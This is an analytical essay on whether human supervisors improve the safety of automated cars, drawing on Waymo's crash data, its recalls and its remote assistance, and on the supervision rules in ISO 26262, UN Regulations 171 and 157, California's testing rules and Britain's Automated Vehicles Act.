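Waymo removed its supervisors one city at a time. The public could ride in its driverless cars in Phoenix from 2020, in San Francisco from 2022, in Los Angeles from 2023 and, on a limited scale, in Austin from 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Driverless freeway rides for the public began only in November 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

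By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven only about 65,000 miles without a supervisor, far too few to show that they crashed no more often than human drivers. Waymo must therefore have relied on other evidence, such as its supervised miles and its simulations of disengagements.

The top goal of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new version of its software and hardware against those criteria before release. It also compares the car's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired human who is already looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The crash record serves as a check after release.

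A safety case for a car with no supervisor on board doesn't need Koopman and Osyk's three claims about the supervisor. But Waymo has to show that the car can detect when it can't continue and stop safely, because nobody on board will catch the failures it doesn't detect. Waymo decides whether a release meets its own criteria, but outsiders can check the crash record because Waymo publishes the data behind it.

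### What the crash record establishes

Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million from 2021 to 2024.

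| Study | Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Waymo | Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | Suspected serious injury or worse | About 2 | About 12 | 85% (40–98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to the police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–76%) |

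Waymo's crash counts are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The 85 per cent for Kusano and colleagues comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the counts beside it are calculated on the assumption that Waymo's current human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles applies. The 203 is calculated from the human rate of 4.06 per million miles in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The intervals are Poisson estimates calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, which makes little difference because the human rates come from billions of miles.

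Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, on surface streets only, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

The IIHS study is the best check on Waymo's figures because an outside body conducted it. Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

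Human drivers include people who are drunk or tired, and many drive old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. None of these studies compares Waymo's crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers.

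The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets is strong for police-reportable crashes and injuries. It is good for serious injuries, although Waymo had only three such crashes. Waymo classes a crash as unknown for serious injury if it can't obtain the police report, but three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction only from 95 to 90 per cent.

The record can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test this separately. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, its mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires. Waymo would only match the national average if each crash killed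 one person. That average is a loose comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

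### What a supervisor could have added

A supervisor who covers 100 miles each working day would need almost 11,000 years to cover Waymo's driverless miles. Over those miles, there were three crashes with serious injuries or deaths for a supervisor to prevent.

Minor injuries were more common, but many were probably beyond a supervisor's control. In 88 of the 183 injury crashes, the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, so in most of the 88 crashes someone probably ran into the Waymo. The other 95 crashes happened on average once every 2.9 million miles, or about once in 114 years of work for one supervisor.

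Keeping supervisors also puts them at risk. Of the 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars in the IIHS study, 25 happened with a supervisor in the car. Waymo's driverless cars had about 13 crashes in which their own airbags went off. If every car had carried a supervisor and crashed as often, each of those crashes would have involved one more person. Supervisors might have prevented some of them, but Waymo would have to weigh that against injuries to its own staff.

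Comparing Waymo's supervised and driverless cars directly would be more informative than these estimates. But companies don't have to report their mileage, or how much of it had a human driver on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that the crash-rate studies are therefore limited to operators that publish their miles.

### Failures that a person might have caught

Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that hardly affect the crash record, because most didn't lead to a crash. Several happened on freeways, which Waymo excludes from its comparison with human drivers.

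On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept the car into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the software could slow down after detecting water but fail to stop.

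An alert supervisor would probably have had time to stop the car. From 40 miles an hour, a car braking hard on a dry road stops in about 23 metres, and even if a wet road doubled that distance, a driver can often see floodwater from farther away. Once the car had slowed to 15 miles an hour, it could have stopped within a few metres. But a supervisor could have taken the slowing as a sign that the car was dealing with the water. A supervisor who waited too long would have been in the car when it went into the creek.

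A supervisor has an even better chance of stopping the car from passing a stopped school bus, because the bus's signals are conspicuous and every licensed driver should know what they mean. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around a stopped bus that had its lights flashing and its stop signs out, which led to a federal investigation. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December after several such incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A supervisor who sees the bus from 100 metres away, in a car travelling at 25 miles an hour, has about nine seconds before the car reaches it, and the car can stop in the last 9 metres.

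The freeway failures were more persistent. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled its fleet in June and resumed the service in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a later recall in which Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere too.

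Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up. He had no way to take over, but a supervisor with a brake pedal could have. At 65 miles an hour, a car needs about 60 metres to stop under hard braking, so a supervisor alerted by a warning sign 500 metres before the closure would have about 15 seconds before having to brake.

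The right response may be less obvious once the car reaches the cones. According to the June recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the problem was partly due to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the car was entering the closed lane to avoid another vehicle, a supervisor who steered back could have hit that vehicle. Stopping in an open freeway lane is also dangerous.

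On 6 November a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). A person would almost certainly have understood what the police wanted, and the encounter lasted long enough for someone in the car to act. Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

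These cases support the diversity argument that a worse driver can catch a better one's mistakes. They were slow, visible and easy for a person to understand. But a supervisor would rarely have seen one. The fleet of 4,488 cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or about one per 16,000 car-days. Even if only a quarter of the cars were using freeways, a supervisor in one of those cars would have waited about 4,000 working days, or 16 years, to see one.

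Restricting where the cars drive can prevent such failures without relying on anyone's attention. Waymo tightened its weather limits on the day of the flood and later took its whole fleet off freeways. But somebody has to discover the problem first, and the repeated construction-zone incidents show that a software fix can fail. While Waymo works on the problem, it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible use of supervisors because the company knows of a weakness they can watch for.

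### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote agents get involved in the following steps:

1. The car recognises that it is in an ambiguous situation and sends a request. Meanwhile, it keeps trying to resolve the situation, and usually succeeds.
2. An agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras.
3. The agent answers the car's question, which is usually multiple-choice, according to Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate* (2026). The agent can also suggest a lane or a path, as Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, explains.
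4. The car considers the answer along with its own sensor data, and either follows or rejects it.

Waymo's remote assistance workers answer within seconds on average, according to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A separate team in the United States handles crashes and can move a stopped car forward at about 3 kilometres an hour to get it out of a lane. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that the team had moved cars this way only in training.

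Waymo also told him that agents are "not passively monitoring" the cars to see when they should intervene, so they wouldn't know that a car had mistaken a closed lane for an open one. Even when a car requests help, a delay of a few seconds is harmless at a blocked junction but far too long if the car is about to hit somebody.

### How many cars one person can serve

About 70 agents can serve a fleet of 3,000 cars because few cars need help at the same time. If each car needs a person 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then on average 30 cars need help at once, and the number almost never exceeds 70.

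But a single problem can affect many cars in the same city at once. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). If one car in ten asked for help at the same moment, 70 agents would receive 300 requests. At five minutes per request, the last cars would wait about 20 minutes, perhaps while blocking a fire engine. A supervisor in each car could have driven it out of the way.

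*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) studies how a small group of remote supervisors could take control of automated cars as well as advise them. In its model, a supervisor takes over when an automated car might collide with a human-driven car while merging onto a highway.

The system decides when to call the supervisor by calculating the earliest time both cars could reach the merge point at maximum acceleration. A car travelling at speed *v* with maximum acceleration *a* covers *vt + ½at²* in time *t*. Suppose the automated car is 120 metres from the merge point at 20 metres a second, the human-driven car is 150 metres away at 30 metres a second, and both can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The automated car could arrive in 4.5 seconds and the human-driven car in 4.1, so a collision is possible after 4.5 seconds. Hickert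 and colleagues allow 5 to 8 seconds for a person to take control safely, so the supervisor should already be in control.

This test is deliberately cautious, so it triggers calls to a supervisor for many merges that would have gone well without one. Automated cars can reduce these calls by making room for each other and by sharing their planned paths, which narrows down where they might be in the next few seconds. Hickert and colleagues calculate that with such cooperation, each car needs less supervision as automated cars become more common.

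The model is useful because it requests human help before anything has gone wrong and doesn't depend on the car detecting its own uncertainty. But it works only for dangers that the system can predict from positions and speeds, so it wouldn't request help with a flood or a police officer's hand signal. Because a human controls the merge, the intended level of safety is that of a capable, attentive human driver. If the car already merges more safely than that, handing over control makes the merge more dangerous.

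### Replacing the supervisor with a simpler machine

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes using a machine to guard against failures of the learned driving software. Its simplest example is automatic emergency braking, in which a radar detects an obstacle and a conventional control system brakes. Engineers can analyse such a system thoroughly if they limit its task, for example to preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour.

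Unlike a human supervisor, an automatic guard doesn't become complacent after years without a failure. It should respond to the thousandth staged obstacle as it did to the first, so engineers can test it repeatedly on a track instead of waiting for the car to fail in traffic. Volvo's standard automatic braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, was such a guard.

Guards can also cause harm by intervening. Bloomfield and Rushby note that emergency braking may respond to a false alarm, or interrupt a manoeuvre that would have avoided the obstacle, and so cause the car to be hit from behind. They suggest adding a second learned system between the driving software and the emergency brake. If the driving software classifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the second system might classify it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that emergency braking is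 not needed. They acknowledge that it is difficult to show how much such diversity helps in a particular case.

A more ambitious design would have the guard check that every planned movement is safe. The guard would then need a model of where the road, vehicles and pedestrians are. If it used the model the driving software builds from its cameras and lidar, it would share that model's mistakes. For example, it would approve a plan to drive through a pedestrian the model had missed. Giving the guard its own simple sensor avoids this, but the guard then has much less information about the scene.

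A simple guard would miss failures like Waymo's. An empty lane behind a row of cones contains nothing for emergency braking to detect, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without coming near an obstacle. To prevent these mistakes, a guard would have to recognise and interpret the lane closure or the bus's signal, and engineers can't yet guarantee that kind of perception. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider trustworthy perception the important long-term challenge. They suggest software that continually predicts what its sensors should detect next and re-evaluates its interpretation when a prediction is far off.

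## What standards and laws require of human supervisors

California requires a company to test its cars with a supervisor for 50,000 miles before testing them without one, as Waymo has done. The state regulates who the supervisor may be and how the company trains them, but it doesn't ask what share of failures they catch. The main British and international rules require a suitable person, a warning or a camera, but none of them limits what share of failures the supervisor may miss.

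### Rules for road tests

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium comes closest to recommending a measurement. Its voluntary 2019 guide, published the year after the Tempe crash, includes tests of safety drivers' awareness and attention, and closed-course training in which faults are deliberately triggered in the car. It also recommends that companies re-evaluate their safety drivers periodically and tell them about software changes. A company that follows this advice will learn how its drivers respond to staged faults, at least when the drivers expect them.

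Britain leaves more to the company. The government's code of practice for trials, which isn't law, calls for a driver or operator, on board or remote, who is ready, able and willing to take control of the test vehicle. PAS 1881, a specification from the national standards body BSI, describes the safety case that a company should write for a trial. The safety case would be a good place to state a miss probability, because it has to explain why this vehicle is safe with this operator. But neither document sets a figure, so a company can rely on training records and shift limits if its reviewers accept them.

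The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced more detailed rules, which the state adopted in April 2026. The full text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The driver must also have three years with a valid licence, at most one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. These experience and record requirements select good drivers, who aren't necessarily good supervisors.

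One requirement does depend on the software. Training must match the driver's experience with the system to the system's "level of technical maturity". A company could read this as a reason to give supervisors of better software more help to stay vigilant, as Koopman and Osyk recommend, or to give them less training because the car makes fewer mistakes.

Companies must now describe their safety case even when applying for a permit to test with a driver. The rules list 14 core elements, including system design, maintenance and cybersecurity, but not the test driver's performance.

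The new rules also replace disengagement reports with monthly reports of system failures. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A company must now report every takeover that responds to a malfunction preventing the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. This removes much of the noise, but the reports still omit failures that test drivers miss. They now also omit needless takeovers, and an outsider would need data on those to estimate how much harm supervisors do.

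The 50,000-mile minimum is too low to test reliably whether a supervisor can catch the failures of a car that drives as well as a human. A car that fails as often as human drivers crash, twice per million miles, would have a 90 per cent chance of finishing those miles without a failure for its supervisor to catch. Even 50,000 failure-free miles would show only that the car fails fewer than 60 times per million miles, or 30 times the human crash rate. The department also reviews the safety case and can ask for more data.

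If a driverless programme has problems, the department can order the company to put a test driver back in the car under certain conditions. This helps more with a known weakness, such as Waymo's in construction zones, than with general doubts about a car that rarely fails.

### Rules for cars sold to the public

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers Level 2 systems in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, which don't include the United States. It acknowledges that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time.

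The drafters' remedy is to have the car monitor the driver. It must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who seems disengaged, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. But the drafters concede that this monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Most of the Volvo drivers who watched an obstacle and then hit it would probably have passed the eye check.

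Manufacturers must also monitor their systems in service. The regulation defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is on and that injures someone or sets off an airbag. A count of these occurrences would include serious failures that drivers missed but not the ones they caught, so nobody could use it to calculate the probability that a driver misses a failure.

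GRVA, the UN working party responsible for the regulation, keeps extending what Level 2 systems may do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* describes a January 2026 meeting at which China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force drafting the amendments replied that they add new uses and aren't meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway's representative welcomed stricter driver monitoring, but worried that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the system would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Despite these concerns, GRVA sent the amendments for a vote in June.

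Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. GRVA amended the text in May and sent it for a vote in November. Omitting these requests may do little harm, since holding the wheel didn't make the Volvo drivers steer sooner. But regulators are expanding what the systems may do before establishing how well people supervise the current ones.

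UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, which allow drivers to look away from the road. The car has to check that the driver is available, for example awake and in their seat, and prompt them to take over when it reaches one of its limits. It must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request, which is about 360 metres at 130 kilometres an hour. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops by itself. Less evidence about the driver is therefore needed than under Regulation 171, but only for the limits that the car detects.

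Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to intervene immediately. A developer therefore can't use a human supervisor to make up for a car that isn't safe enough on its own. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

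Some of these cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, so they will need a "user-in-charge" who can drive the rest. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* explains that this person isn't responsible for how the car drives in self-driving mode. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) also protects them after they take over if an offence results from what the car did earlier, as long as they have since driven as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Someone who takes the wheel a second before an unavoidable crash should therefore not get the blame for it.

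Whether the handover itself is safe remains an open question, which the draft safety principles in *Automated Vehicles* leave to other parts of the regulatory framework. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the Act is expected to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

| Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Evidence about the human | Change as the system improves |
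|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium's guide | Voluntary | Selection, training, staged faults | Periodic re-evaluation, briefings on new software |
| British code and PAS 1881 | Voluntary | Whatever the company puts in its safety case | Left to the company |
| California's testing rules | Adopted, partly phased in | Driving record, completed training | Training has to match the system's maturity |
| UN Regulation 171 | In force, with further amendments sent for votes in June and November | Hands or eyes, checked by the car | Stricter monitoring, but also more permitted uses |
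| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Availability, checked by the car | None |
| Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, not fully implemented | Rules on handover still to come | Not yet known |

### Controllability as a credit for the driver

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics, engineers rate how easily the driver could avoid harm in each hazardous event. They call this controllability. They also rate how severe the injuries could be and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design.

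A fault that could kill someone in everyday driving requires level D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could control it, level C if at least 90 per cent but fewer than 99 per cent could, and level B if at least 99 per cent could. The manufacturer can therefore build the system to a lower level when more drivers could control the fault.

Crediting drivers with catching failures is reasonable if they perform as expected. For random hardware faults, the standard's target is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D, and less than one per 10 million at level B. If drivers miss one failure in a hundred, a system that only just meets the level B target has one uncaught failure per billion hours. If they miss 60 per cent, it has one every 17 million hours, which is six times the failure rate of a system that only just meets the level D target with no help from the driver.

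The evidence for the credit can be weak. The standard's guidance accepts a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as support for the middle rating. The rating requires that 90 per cent of drivers would succeed, but such a test shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least about 85 per cent would. Showing 90 per cent would take 29 drivers, all of whom succeed, for the same reason that a supervisor needs 29 demands without a miss. Because 28 per cent of the Volvo drivers crashed, the manufacturer would have received no credit for that hazard.

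In her doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, Monkhouse (2022) explains that engineers often rely on expert judgement instead of running a test. She considers this workable for ordinary cars, whose controls have hardly changed in a century, and describes a European project in which simulator results agreed with ratings made at a desk.

These ratings work because the driver is already driving. Monkhouse gives the example of a limit on engine faults, under which the car may not exceed the acceleration the driver has asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. In that second the car gains about 5 extra kilometres an hour, and a driver with a foot on the accelerator will feel it and ease off. If the software is choosing the speed, the driver has not asked for any acceleration to compare with, and the person in the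 seat may assume the software chose the extra speed.

According to Monkhouse, the ratings assume that the driver is always in control and responsible, that the driver is always aware of the surroundings, and that a faulty system can safely switch itself off. Automation undermines all three assumptions. A driver can keep steering with a heavier wheel when power steering assistance fails, but nobody may be steering when automated steering switches off in a bend.

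Engineers also rate each hazard without considering how long the supervisor has gone without seeing the system fail. A developer could therefore make a system far more reliable and keep the same controllability rating, even though its supervisors had become much less likely to respond. The safest choice for a very reliable system is to design it to the safety level that would apply if nobody intervened.

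ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a higher integrity level wouldn't address crashes that happen while every component is working. An automated car can cause such a crash, for example, by misreading the road or by doing something the human doesn't expect. Monkhouse argues that developers should treat shared control as a possible cause of hazards as long as safety depends on human oversight.

Monkhouse proposes that the developer list the abilities that driving requires and work out whether the human or the system is responsible for each. The developer then looks for unsafe actions by either, and for ways in which their interaction could lead to a crash. She turns the results into an argument pattern, a template for the part of a safety case that deals with shared control, and tries it on an automated lane-keeping system, including the transfer of control.

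The template makes it harder for a developer to write "the driver will intervene" without further explanation. It would probably have exposed Uber's assumption that a safety driver would intervene during the one second when the software delayed braking. But a list of the ways a supervisor can fail doesn't show how often they will, so the developer still needs evidence for the miss probability. Monkhouse calls the method a proof of concept that engineers in product development have yet to test.

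### Legal responsibility and the ability to intervene

Regulators have sound reasons to keep a human responsible. If the law names a driver, crash victims know whom to claim against and insurers know whom they are covering. A human may also notice dangers that the system's designers did not foresee. Regulation 171 reflects both reasons. It leaves responsibility with the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre, because the system may not recognise every condition it meets. It also states that the system may not comply fully with every country's traffic rules, and that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this".

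A law can deem a supervisor responsible for a crash that the supervisor was unable to prevent, which is part of Hars's objection to supervision laws. Legal responsibility gives people a reason to behave differently, so it may persuade a supervisor to put away a phone, but it doesn't help one who is watching the road and expects the car to brake. Fear of prosecution could even make supervisors take over more often when they don't need to.

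Clear liability doesn't require a supervisor either. Under the British Act, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which Ashfords expects will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. Victims and regulators can then hold someone to account even if nobody was watching the road. The main remaining reason to require a supervisor is protection against unknown faults, which depends on how well the supervisor performs.

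The law can address how well supervisors perform. Regulation 157 gives drivers time to respond, and California applies truck drivers' limits on working hours to people who test heavy automated vehicles, though its rules for test drivers don't limit hours for those in cars. A regulator could also require companies to stage faults during ordinary shifts and report how many their supervisors missed. If a company couldn't show that its supervisors were good enough, the regulator could still require them as a precaution, but it would have to judge the car as if it had no supervisor.
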